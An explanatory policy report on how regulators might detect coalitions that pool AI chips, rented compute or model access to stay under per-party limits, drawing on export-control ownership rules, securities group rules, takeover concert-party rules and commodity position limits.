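# Detecting coalitions that accumulate control over AI compute or model access

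## What these coalitions are and why anyone looks for them

Governments and AI companies limit who may buy advanced AI chips, rent large amounts of computing power, or use the most capable AI models. Most of these limits apply to each party separately, so several parties working together can hold more than any of them could alone, while each stays within its own limit. Detecting such a coalition means finding out that seemingly separate buyers, renters or users are working together, and then working out how much they hold in total.

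By May 2026, the US government had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The H200 is a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia, which had not yet delivered any under these approvals. Suppose three of the companies each bought 70,000 chips and used all 210,000 to train one model that they would share. Each company would be within its limit, but together they would have almost three times what any one of them is allowed. An official who checked the three purchase records separately would find nothing wrong.

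In March 2026, the officials considering the cap planned to count comparable chips from Nvidia's rival AMD towards each customer's 75,000, according to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*. As reported, the plan covers a customer who buys from both suppliers, but not two customers who pool their chips for one project. Outsiders also can't easily tell what the limit for a single customer is, which they would need to know to judge whether a group has exceeded it. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) relayed figures from a committee of the House of Representatives showing that the government approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent between December 2025 and May 2026. Tencent may still have stayed within a 75,000-chip cap, because it may not have bought all the chips it was approved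 for.

### What counts as a coalition

In this report, a coalition is two or more parties who coordinate, whether or not they say so, to make their compute (computing power treated as a resource) or model access serve a common purpose. The parties can be companies, public agencies or individuals. They don't need a written contract or a sinister purpose. An ordinary sale doesn't count as coordination, so a data centre that rents chips to a bank is not in a coalition with the bank. The distinction is less clear when the supplier starts helping to train the customer's model.

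A merger, unlike a coalition, leaves only one party, so a limit on each party applies to the merged company as a whole. The merger also usually leaves a public record. Members of a coalition stay legally separate, so the limit applies to each of them but not to their combined compute or access.

Whether companies form a coalition depends on what they do, not on who owns their shares. Companies with no common owner may share all their chips, while subsidiaries of one conglomerate may have had no contact with each other. Regulators often go by ownership anyway because shareholdings leave records. In September 2025, for instance, the US extended certain export restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by firms on its restricted party lists, but it soon suspended the rule (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025).

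Parties that merely behave alike are easy to mistake for a coalition. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several Chinese companies using Nvidia chips outside China. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 of them through an Indonesian data centre. Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in other data centres in Southeast Asia. The companies could have done this without coordinating, because each had the same reason to act. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, they could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad. Their combined access may well matter to policy, but it is not evidence that anyone controls all of it.

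### What the members hold, and how they get it

Chips are the most tangible of the resources. A developer can buy them from the manufacturer or through a distributor (Lenovo and Foxconn were among the approved distributors in the H200 case) and install them in its own data centre. Few can afford this at scale, so many developers rent. A compute provider is a company that rents out computing power, such as a cloud company or a data centre operator. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also applies the term to companies such as Meta that mainly supply themselves, because otherwise an AI company could escape oversight by classing its own usage as internal. The paper describes close partnerships with one or two large providers as a middle route between owning and renting, citing OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google.

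Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. A developer gets weights by training a model, downloading a published one, licensing one, or stealing one. Permission to use a restricted model gives less control, because its developer keeps the weights on its own servers, answers requests from approved accounts, and can withdraw approval. This difference matters a lot to a coalition because one member can copy weights to all the others, while permission normally belongs to a named customer, who may or may not be passing the answers on.

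Suppliers use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what the service is for. Banks have had a duty to run such checks for decades as part of the effort against money laundering, but cloud companies mostly have not. In June 2026, CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* said US cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers, though they probably collected some information on the largest ones. A US rule of November 2026 pushes chip sellers and foreign data centres towards such checks.

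These rules repeatedly use two units of measurement, FLOP and total processing performance (TPP). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. TPP is closer to a measure of speed. Under US export regulations, it is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Export controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of a group of chips.

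The November 2026 rule requires a licence once a data centre gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. That is the output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The cap of 75,000 chips in the opening case is a hundred times as large, but it limits purchases under a licence, whereas the 12 million figure is the point at which a licence is required. At peak speed, which no real training run achieves, 75,000 H200s would perform 10^26 operations in about 16 days, while 750 would need more than four years. A group can therefore be large when measured in TPP but negligible when measured in total operations, so an investigator has to know which limit is at stake before adding up the group's compute.

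### Four reasons for looking

Most of the rules so far were written for export control. The US has tried to keep its competitors, above all China, from using advanced chips to speed up their military and surveillance AI. According to Tan, supporters of extending the controls to rented chips argue that it is inconsistent to forbid the sale of a chip but allow its remote use. They worry about groups in particular because a foreign user can spread one training job over several data centres and hide its owners behind shell companies.

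Sceptics answer that the individual renters are small. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be enough to adjust an existing frontier model but are orders of magnitude short of the number needed to train a new one. This objection works better against alarm about INF Tech than against looking for coalitions, because renters could pool small holdings into a large one. But Tan gives no example of separate Chinese renters who pooled their chips, and for now the threat is more a possibility that follows from the rules than a documented pattern.

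Safety regulators are concerned with dangerous capabilities. They expect the most dangerous ones to appear first in models that take enormous compute to train, so they treat training compute as a usable sign of which developers need watching. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. In the US, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues point out that such schemes rely on what companies choose to report about themselves, and that companies have growing incentives to obscure that information.

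A threshold of this kind applies to the model, so developers can't avoid it by splitting the training between them. Suppose two developers each contribute 6 × 10^25 FLOP to one joint model. The model has used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold regardless of who supplied the compute. The duty still applies, but neither developer's provider sees a run large enough to stand out. Under the 75,000-chip cap, by contrast, three cooperating buyers may not have broken any rule.

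Competition authorities look for groups that operate openly. The market for large-scale compute has few sellers, and some of them are also partners of leading AI developers. Authorities worry that a cloud company could gain an owner's influence without a takeover that would trigger review, or that rivals could find the chips they need already committed. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that these relationships had drawn an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission and an investigation by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Such cases depend on whether the partners still compete and whether other companies can still do so, not on the partners' nationality or any model's FLOP count.

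The remaining reason is the fear that a few people could gain power that nobody can check. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. People with this fear argue that sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of that work without refusing, so a few people with private control of them, including insiders at one company or government, would need far fewer accomplices. They look for coalitions because a safeguard that requires several people to approve a dangerous action fails if those people are already acting together.

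These four searches turn up different groups. Five executives who secretly share control of their own company's best model look like one customer to a chip seller and one firm to a competition authority, and the company may have filed all its safety reports on time. A national partnership between a cloud giant and a developer interests the competition authority but perhaps not export control officials. The two developers with their joint model may be small players in an uncrowded market, both American, and still owe a report to a safety regulator. A data centre that screens its customers for Chinese parent companies would correctly approve all of these groups.

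### Discovery, attribution and judgement

Whatever the reason for looking, the work involves three tasks that people often treat as one. Discovery is learning that a group exists. Attribution is deciding which chips, computing time or model access belong to it, and how much they add up to. Judgement is deciding whether the group does harm or breaks a rule.

Even if an informant reveals that the three buyers with 70,000 chips each run a joint project, it may still be unclear whether their coalition is over the cap. If each company lends the project 20,000 chips and keeps 50,000 for its own business, the project has 60,000, fewer than any one of the companies could have bought for it alone. The answer then depends on whether one counts all 210,000 chips the members own or only the 60,000 they have pooled. Further investigation of the companies can't settle that, so someone has to make a rule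 about which chips count.

Existing rules do not always make clear when to count separate customers together. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), US officials say that a licensing requirement older than the November 2026 rule already covers, among other cases, chips in a data centre where one restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that it takes more than half of the compute. Three restricted companies that each rent a third of the compute would all fall below that threshold, even though together they use the whole data centre. The November rule sets a much lower limit, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it does not clearly settle whether an operator must combine the access it gives to separate restricted customers. An operator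 may therefore know who all its customers are and still not know which figure to compare with the limit.

Technical evidence helps more with attributing activity than with judging it. Heim and colleagues think that providers can probably tell from billing records and basic hardware data whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the job has used. They do not think that providers can currently verify details such as what data went into the model without direct access to the customer's code and data. A provider might establish that three customers used a certain number of chips over the same six weeks without knowing whether their work was dangerous.

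Judgements about the same facts can also change. In May 2026 Tan described the Chinese rentals as "perfectly legal", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. According to National Law Review, BIS took the position in November that its rules had prohibited supplying such computing power to China since 2023.

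Keeping judgement separate matters mainly because so much pooling is lawful and useful. Cloud computing lets many customers share equipment that few of them could afford to buy. Universities run joint clusters, companies form research ventures, and data centres pass work between sites to keep machines busy. Treating every shared cluster as suspect would mostly flag arrangements like these, and the results would go to agencies with little time to read them. Tan notes that checks on hardware exports alone already stretch BIS.

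## Treating companies with common owners as one party

A restricted company can set up a second company to order chips for it. Until September 2025, US export rules did little to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that exporters generally need a licence to supply. A listing applied to the named company and its branches in the same country, but not to legally separate subsidiaries. BIS had to find those subsidiaries and list them individually, and it acknowledged in the Federal Register (2025) that a listed company could keep creating new ones.

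The alternative is to decide by ownership. An aggregation rule adds up the holdings of several parties and compares the total with a limit. When the holdings are shares in a company, the rule is an ownership test. One example is the suspended US Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) modelled on an older US Treasury test.

### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

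The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions and designates "blocked persons", whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they generally may not deal. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) extends these restrictions to any company in which blocked persons own 50 percent or more, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list.

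To apply the rule, a bank or exporter adds the shares that blocked persons hold in their own names to those they hold through intermediate companies. Shares held through an intermediate company count only if blocked persons own at least half of that company. The rule applies once the total across all blocked persons reaches 50 percent.

The newest part of the rule is adding up the stakes of several owners. According to the law firm White & Case, guidance from 2008 already covered a company in which one blocked party held half, but until August 2014 OFAC informally advised that several smaller stakes did not combine. Three blocked persons with a third each could therefore own an entire company without it becoming blocked. OFAC's *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)* explains that the agency now adds such stakes together even if it blocked the owners under unrelated sanctions programmes.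 OFAC doesn't have to prove that the owners form a coalition, or even that they have ever spoken to each other, so combined stakes that reach half are not evidence of a coalition.

### The Affiliates Rule, with an example

The Affiliates Rule covers foreign companies that are at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, meaning those on the Entity List, on a separate list of military end users, or under certain sanctions. The rule does not cover American companies, even those wholly owned by a listed party. Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) confirms that shares pass down a chain of companies as they do under the Treasury's method.

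If two listed firms, A and B, own 30 percent and 20 percent of company X, their combined stake is exactly 50 percent and the rule covers X. X also owns 50 percent of company Y. Because X is now restricted, its stake brings Y under the rule too. But A and B's combined economic share of Y is only 25 percent, half of X's 50 percent. If Y owned half of another company, the rule would cover that one too, at an economic share of 12.5 percent.

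If B sells one percentage point of X to an unlisted buyer, the listed firms' total falls to 49 percent and the rule no longer covers X. X's stake in Y then stops counting, so the rule no longer covers Y either, unless listed firms hold at least half of Y in some other way. Yet A and B's combined economic share of Y has fallen by only half a percentage point. Giving X a larger stake in Y would not bring Y back under the rule, as the last row of the table shows.

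| Listed firms' stake in X | X's stake in Y | Listed firms' economic share of Y | Rule covers X | Rule covers Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (30 + 20) | 50% | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| 49% (30 + 19) | 50% | 24.5% | No | No |
| 49% (30 + 19) | 100% | 49% | No | No |

Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* describes the rule that causes the jump. When blocked persons own less than half of an intermediate company, none of its shareholdings count in later sums, not even a part proportional to the blocked persons' stake. In one of OFAC's examples, a blocked person owns 25 percent of each of two companies, which each own half of a third. That person's economic share of the third company is 25 percent, the same as A and B's share of Y in the first row, yet OFAC does not treat the third company as blocked.

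This makes little sense as a measure of who profits, but it works better as a rough measure of power. A and B together hold half of X's ordinary voting shares, so they could at least block decisions there if they acted together, and X could do the same at Y. An owner with a quarter of each of two intermediate companies may not be able to block decisions anywhere.

A company covered by the rule is subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners. In BIS's example in the Federal Register, one owner needs a licence for every item subject to US export rules, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. The other owner needs a licence for fewer items, and BIS decides each application case by case. Their joint subsidiary is subject to the first owner's terms, even if that owner has only 15 percent and the other has 35. Listed firms therefore can't get milder terms for a subsidiary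 by giving the larger stake to the less restricted owner.

Under the BIS rule, an exporter that knows a listed firm owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out the percentage. If it can't, it must apply for a licence under the requirements that apply to the listed owner, unless an exception is available. The application must name the listed owner and describe the attempts to determine its share. An exporter that knows of no listed owner may ship without a licence, but liability is strict. If listed firms turn out to own at least half of the customer, the exporter has broken the rule, and BIS considers its ignorance only when setting the penalty.

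Because this arithmetic covers ownership shares and not chips, it can show that X and Y are both restricted customers, but not whether their purchases count towards one cap.

### Suspended until January 2027

The Affiliates Rule is not currently in force. A BIS notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended all of it for a year from 10 November 2025. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). When the two governments extended the truce, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule has not changed and will return after that date unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

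Until then, the old standard applies. The Entity List does not automatically cover a legally separate foreign company, even if a listed firm owns all of it. The Treasury's rule remains in force, but it applies only to owners whom OFAC has blocked. In the Affiliates Rule, BIS invited public comments, including on a threshold below 50 percent. It has not yet considered them, so the threshold could still change.

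### Who directs the company, and where its parent is

A control test applies when one party has the power to direct a company, whatever share it owns. Suppose a listed firm owns 10 percent of a data centre operator, but a shareholder agreement lets it appoint most of the directors and decide whose work runs on the chips. A control test would treat the two as one party. The 50 percent rule would not, because OFAC says it "speaks only to ownership and not to control". National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the Affiliates Rule has the same limit, so board seats and management rights do not trigger it.

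Officials can fill the gap case by case. OFAC may block a company individually if it finds that a blocked person controls it. Even before then, Americans may not sign a contract with a blocked executive who acts for an unblocked company. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that goods may end up with the listed firm, and it can put a company on the Entity List at any level of ownership. But somebody has to notice the connection first, whereas the percentage rule applies automatically.

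A general control test would avoid this problem but would be much harder to apply. An exporter can add up shareholdings if it has the figures. It would need to read shareholder agreements to judge control, though it usually has no right to see them, and then decide how much influence amounts to direction. Two careful exporters could reach different answers about the same customer. A control test would also sometimes be less strict, since an investor with 50 percent of the shares and no votes might meet the ownership test but fail the control test.

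The chip rules instead depend on where a company, or the ultimate parent at the top of its corporate chain, has its headquarters. WilmerHale notes that the US already restricted exports of certain advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The November 2026 rule applies the same test to rented computing power. The test can also loosen restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have an American ultimate parent.

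The headquarters test and the Affiliates Rule can give opposite results. If X is a Japanese company run from Tokyo, A and B are Chinese, and thousands of small Japanese investors own the other half, the Affiliates Rule would cover X. The headquarters test probably would not, because neither A nor B is obviously X's parent. But the headquarters test does cover a wholly owned Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company that appears on no list. The Affiliates Rule does not, because it adds up only the stakes of listed parties.

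For advanced chips, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less than it seems, at least where the owner is an ordinary Chinese parent company. The suspension leaves a larger gap for minority owners who jointly hold half of a company. BIS appears to want some information about them anyway. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of whether a foreign data centre checks if its customers are directly or indirectly "owned or controlled" from the restricted countries. Such a check covers more than where a customer's parent has its headquarters.

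### Affiliates in AI law and in developers' terms

AI safety law has borrowed the idea of common control for a different purpose, which is to measure a developer's size. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines an affiliate as a person who controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The law's most demanding duties apply to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

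A developer therefore can't avoid these duties by moving its sales into a sister company. But the law combines affiliates' revenue, not their computing power, and only if they have a common controller. Two independent developers with $300 million each in revenue would apparently both stay below the revenue threshold even if they trained a model together.

In September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its terms of service to exclude organisations whose ownership puts them under control from regions it does not serve, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. In an equal joint venture between a Chinese and a French company, Chinese ownership would not exceed 50 percent, but Anthropic could still exclude the venture under the broader wording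 on control. The percentage decides the clear cases, and the wording on control leaves Anthropic some discretion over the rest. Such discretion is simpler for a company choosing its customers than for a government that may have to defend its decisions in court.

### For and against a fixed percentage

The main argument for a fixed percentage is predictability. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* calls the Treasury's version a bright line that businesses can rely on, though they often have to pay for screening tools. BIS chose the same figure partly because exporters already had procedures for it. The percentage also applies to a new subsidiary from the day it is created, which addresses the problem BIS had with listing companies individually.

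The Affiliates Rule does shift a lot of work to exporters. The government's screening list would no longer name every restricted company, so a customer's absence from the list would be weak evidence that it was unrestricted. Winston & Strawn estimated that the rule added "many thousands" of foreign companies, whereas BIS expected only 245 more licence applications a year. The figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that many exporters would drop an affected customer rather than apply.

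Evaders can also stay just below a published threshold. The owners of X need only sell 1 percent to a friend. OFAC tells companies to check that such sales really happened and were not shams, and under BIS's guidance a 49 percent stake should still alert an exporter. These measures make evasion riskier, but an exporter who looks into the customer and finds nothing wrong may go ahead.

Missing information is a more serious weakness. The relevant owner is the person who ultimately owns or profits from a company, through any intermediate companies. This beneficial owner may not be the shareholder on paper. BIS itself refers to opaque ownership structures and poor access to accurate data in some jurisdictions. The resulting errors mostly understate how much of a customer listed firms own. If an exporter can trace 30 percent of a customer to listed firms and can't identify who holds the rest,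 the true share may be anywhere from 30 to 100 percent. A group that carefully hides its stakes will therefore tend to look less restricted than one that does not.

The rule can also be too broad. If ten listed firms each bought 5 percent of a company as an investment and none had a seat on its board, the Affiliates Rule would still cover the company. BIS allows such a company to ask for an exclusion, and it expected about 35 requests a year from companies covered because of the Entity List or the military list. This is a reasonable safeguard for a business that can afford lawyers and wait for an answer, but the restrictions apply while it waits.

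Lowering the threshold to, say, 25 percent would catch more owners who control a company with a minority stake. It would also catch more passive investors, and exporters would have to trace many more small holdings through the same incomplete records. A 50 percent threshold seems a sensible default for stopping a restricted firm from buying through its subsidiaries, since such firms usually own most or all of the subsidiary. It works poorly for finding partners who have planned around it, and no ownership threshold would group buyers who have no common owner and are linked only by an agreement.

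## Treating parties who agree as one party

Securities and commodity regulators have dealt for decades with investors who act together but have no common owner. They usually use an agreement test, an aggregation rule that treats parties as one if they have an understanding with each other. American law on shareholder groups, British and European takeover rules, and American limits on commodity trading all contain such a test. These tests differ in what the parties must have agreed to do and in how much a regulator has to prove.

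### Shareholder groups in the United States

An investor who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed American company's voting shares has to disclose the stake publicly. Three investors who own 2 percent each and act independently have nothing to disclose. But if they act together to buy, hold, vote or sell the shares, section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act treats them as one person with 6 percent, and they have to disclose it.

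The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law, explains in the Federal Register (2023) that Congress wanted to stop investors from seeking control of a company together while each stayed at or just below the disclosure threshold. A group's total includes all the shares of that class that its members own. If three members together hold 6 percent, one member's purchase of another 1 percent from an outsider raises the total to 7 percent, but a purchase from another member leaves it at 6. Each member has its own duty to report. Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments Beneficial Ownership Reporting* gives a deadline of five business days for Schedule 13D, the fuller of the two disclosure forms.

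The law has no list of relationships that make people a group. Whoever alleges that a group exists has to prove it from the circumstances, and the members may have written nothing down. Courts have accepted indirect evidence such as a common plan, strategy meetings with lawyers, a pattern of coordinated purchases, attempts to recruit others, and shared dissatisfaction with a company's managers. None of these is unusual among shareholders, so a case normally needs more than one.

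In 2022 the SEC proposed to rewrite its rule on groups without the word "agree". Many investors objected that ordinary conversations could then turn them into a group. The SEC replied that it had never intended that result, dropped the change and published guidance instead. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the SEC left open whether an express or implied agreement is strictly necessary. This may matter little in practice, because the SEC accepts that the evidence must show at least an informal arrangement or coordination in pursuit of a common purpose.

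Under the guidance, the three investors are not a group if they meet, complain about the company's strategy and jointly submit a non-binding proposal to the annual meeting. An investor also does not join a group by announcing how she will vote. But if the three sign an agreement to vote together for new directors, the SEC would regard that sort of commitment as evidence of a group.

### Acting in concert in takeovers

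The UK's Takeover Code, which the Takeover Panel administers, has a narrower purpose and stronger presumptions. Under the Code, people act in concert if they cooperate, under a formal or informal understanding, to gain or strengthen control of a company or to defeat a bid for it. The three investors with 6 percent might well be acting in concert, but their stake would be too small to require them to bid for the company.

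Three shareholders with 11 percent of a company each would together hold 33 percent. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Takeover Panel extends concert party rules to funds and their investors*, people acting in concert who reach 30 percent may have to offer cash for everyone else's shares. The same applies if they hold between 30 and 50 percent and buy more. The Panel treats them as a single person, so one member can trigger the duty for the group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Acting in concert under the UK Takeover Code* (2023) warns that part of a large organisation might trigger it by buying shares without adding up what the other parts own.

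The EU's 2004 takeover directive similarly defines acting in concert as cooperation with the bidder or the target company under an agreement that may be tacit or unwritten. Each member state sets its own percentage that triggers a compulsory bid.

Under the British presumptions, the Takeover Panel does not have to prove every link between parties. *Presumptions of the definition of “acting in concert” and related matters* (2022) lists parties who are presumed to be acting in concert "unless the contrary is established", including companies under the same control, a company and its directors, close relatives, and a bidder and its investment advisers. A 30 percent stake in another company's share capital also creates the presumption. Until February 2023 the threshold was 20 percent.

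A party can overturn a presumption by showing that it decides for itself. For example, the Takeover Panel normally presumes that a company acts with its pension scheme, but it will usually accept that they are separate if an independent manager has full discretion over the scheme's shares. Under a Takeover Panel text (2008), the Panel could still require a party that had overturned a presumption to disclose its dealings privately.

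During a bid, the bidder usually agrees with the Panel who belongs to its group. If the parties deny any connection, the Panel has to infer one, as it did with investors in Rangers, a Glasgow football club. One of them, David King, had not bought the disputed shares himself and did not appear to control the company that had. The Takeover Appeal Board still found in 2017 that he had acted in concert with other investors. Nabarro's *Acting in concert revisited* (2017) concludes from the case that such a group can form in no fixed way and that the Code applies to the people behind corporate structures.

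### Position limits in commodity markets

The closest precedent for a cap on chips is in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a commodity on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many of certain of these contracts one trader may hold, partly to prevent anyone from cornering a market.

Under 17 CFR 150.4, as the CFTC explained in 2016, traders generally have to combine three kinds of positions: those whose trading they control, those in which they own 10 percent or more, and those of anyone with whom they act under an "express or implied agreement or understanding". An earlier version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation of positions* (2003), applied the limits to traders who had agreed to act together as if they were "a single individual". If the limit is 5,000 contracts and three such traders hold 2,000 each, they are 1,000 over. They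 have to keep their combined contracts within the limit but, unlike shareholders, don't have to announce their understanding to the public.

The 10 percent threshold is a presumption that applies even if nobody has agreed to anything. In some cases, an owner can escape it by notifying the CFTC that the two businesses trade independently and do not know each other's trading decisions. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Recent CFTC Rule Changes* describes another trigger from 2016, "substantially identical" trading, which applies to someone with positions in several accounts or funds that follow the same strategy. Two strangers who happen to choose the same strategy don't have to combine their holdings.

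When a group hides its agreement, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has to prove it from circumstantial evidence. In the 1970s, members of the Hunt family of Texas each stayed within the 3-million-bushel limit on soybean futures but together held several times that amount. The CFTC sued, and in 1979 a federal appeals court agreed that they had acted together.

### Agreement and imitation

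People who behave alike may have no understanding with one another. Competition law has had to be strict about this, because rivals in the same market often respond to the same prices in the same way. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The US Supreme Court held that the companies' similar behaviour was not enough for the case to proceed, because each could have had its own reasons not to expand. Courts want some further fact that makes independent action less likely, such as a decision that would have cost a company money unless its rivals did the same.

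The Chinese companies that separately rented chips in Southeast Asia would pass this test easily, since each had an obvious reason of its own. It would look more like coordination if one company bought 70,000 chips and almost no networking equipment while another bought enough equipment for 140,000, because neither purchase would make much sense without the other. An investigator would still have to rule out a delayed order or a planned expansion.

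Shareholder law has a similar dispute. When activist funds buy shares in a company and press it to change, other funds often buy soon afterwards. Critics call these followers a "wolf pack" and suspect that the activist tipped them off in advance. Such a tip is valuable because share prices tend to rise when an activist discloses its stake. A study that the SEC cites in the Federal Register found an average abnormal return of 7 percent around these disclosures. This return indicates how much a follower could gain from a tip, but it does not show how many followers receive one.

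Some investors wanted the SEC to treat anyone who gives or receives a tip about an activist's coming disclosure as part of a group. Opponents replied that a fund may already have planned to buy and can't stop an activist from sharing the news. Under the SEC's guidance, the outcome depends on why people acted. Suppose an activist tells two funds about its coming disclosure because it wants them to buy. If the first fund buys as a direct result, it and the activist may be a group. The second fund does not join the group just by hearing the news, even if it already owns shares. A third fund that notices the rising price and buys on its own is not part of the group either.

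This distinction is sensible, but applying it requires evidence of motive. The first fund can say that it already intended to buy, and the SEC would need messages, draft orders or a witness to show otherwise. The same problem would arise with AI developers. If a developer announces a huge new data centre, two rivals may respond by ordering as many chips as it did, without any understanding between the companies. But if the developer privately tells two partners how large a training run it plans, so that they will reserve matching capacity, the three are probably coordinating.

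### Wording a test for compute

A compute rule could borrow the American idea of acting for a common purpose, the British presumptions and the CFTC's use of a cap. Its text might read:

> Two or more parties count as one if they cooperate, under any kind of understanding, to train, run or control the same AI model. Their total includes all the compute they hold, except what they show they use for something else. Before that total passes the limit, every member must report the group and obtain any permission that a single party would need. Unless they show that they decide independently, parties count as cooperating if they are under common control, share a model's unpublished weights, or regularly run parts of each other's workloads. Similar purchases, a common supplier, published research and discussions about safety are not enough on their own to establish cooperation.

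The shared purpose has to be specific. Much of the industry cooperates on "AI" through shared software, standards bodies and academic papers, so a test that broad would treat companies as one party even if they had never exchanged computing time. Naming a particular model is narrower, but a group could try to avoid the test by dividing its work into several nominally separate models. A regulator might therefore have to include successive versions of a model and models that members combine later.

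Securities law counts everything the members of a group hold. Applied to the three buyers who lend some of their chips to a joint project, that rule would give a starting total of 210,000 chips. The total would fall to 60,000 if the buyers could show that the rest served their own businesses. This approach puts the burden of proof on the parties who have the records, but it also gives them a reason to present those records selectively.

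The timing of reports on training runs differs from section 13(d), under which investors report after crossing the threshold. The market can still learn from a late report who owns a company, but by the time a regulator receives a late report about a training run, several coalition members may already have copies of the finished model, which the regulator can't easily take back.

The exclusion for safety discussions is a counterpart to the SEC's guidance on conversations between shareholders. Developers sometimes need to warn each other about a dangerous capability or a flaw in their safeguards. If every such warning created a legal risk, lawyers would advise developers to give fewer of them. The exclusion would no longer apply if a discussion ended in an agreement to pool chips.

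To prove a hidden understanding, an investigator could look for the kinds of evidence that courts accept in shareholder cases. A joint training schedule would show a common plan, and letters inviting other companies to contribute chips would show recruitment. Payments between members, or orders timed so that each supplies what another lacks, would strengthen the case. The presumptions would help if such evidence were missing, but only once the investigator knew about the shared weights or workloads that trigger them.

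How much proof to demand depends on the consequences of the finding. A mistaken finding under section 13(d) may leave an investor with some paperwork and legal fees, whereas one under a chip cap could halt a company's work for months. Regulators could reasonably require a report on fairly modest evidence and demand more before seizing chips or punishing anyone.

### Four arrangements under the test

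Suppose a limit of 75,000 chips applied to every party, and five universities each committed 20,000 chips to one research model. The universities would count as one party with 100,000 chips and would need permission to continue, even if the project were harmless. Needing permission would not imply wrongdoing, but the universities could lose a research season if approval were slow.

Small contributors would need some relief from proving what all their other chips are for. The regulator could follow the Takeover Code, which presumes that every investor in a company formed to make a bid is acting in concert with that company. If an investor has 10 percent or less of the company, however, the Panel normally leaves out the rest of the investor's organisation, provided those parts are independent. Between 10 and 30 percent, the Panel decides case by case. A sixth university that supplied 8,000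 chips would have about 7 percent of the enlarged project, so the regulator could normally ignore the chips in its separate hospital network.

A cloud company with 200 customers would not be in a group with them, because it agrees only to sell each one computing time and the customers have no understanding with one another. That would change if the company divided one training job among three customers and they knew it. It might also change if customers paid the company to choose and train models at its own discretion, because the company would then do more than supply computing time. The Takeover Code similarly treats a fund manager with such discretion as having an interest in the shares it manages.

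The older rules differ on how to treat two developers with a common investor. If one fund owned 12 percent of both, it would generally have to count both companies' positions under the CFTC's 10 percent threshold, although neither company would have to count the other's. The Takeover Panel would presume nothing from a 12 percent stake. If the fund held 30 percent of the votes in each company, the Panel would regard both as under the fund's control and presume that they acted together. The 30 percent threshold seems better suited to compute, because an investor with 12 percent usually can't decide what a company's chips are used for. But a fund with any stake could introduce the two developers and arrange a joint training run, which would make them a group.

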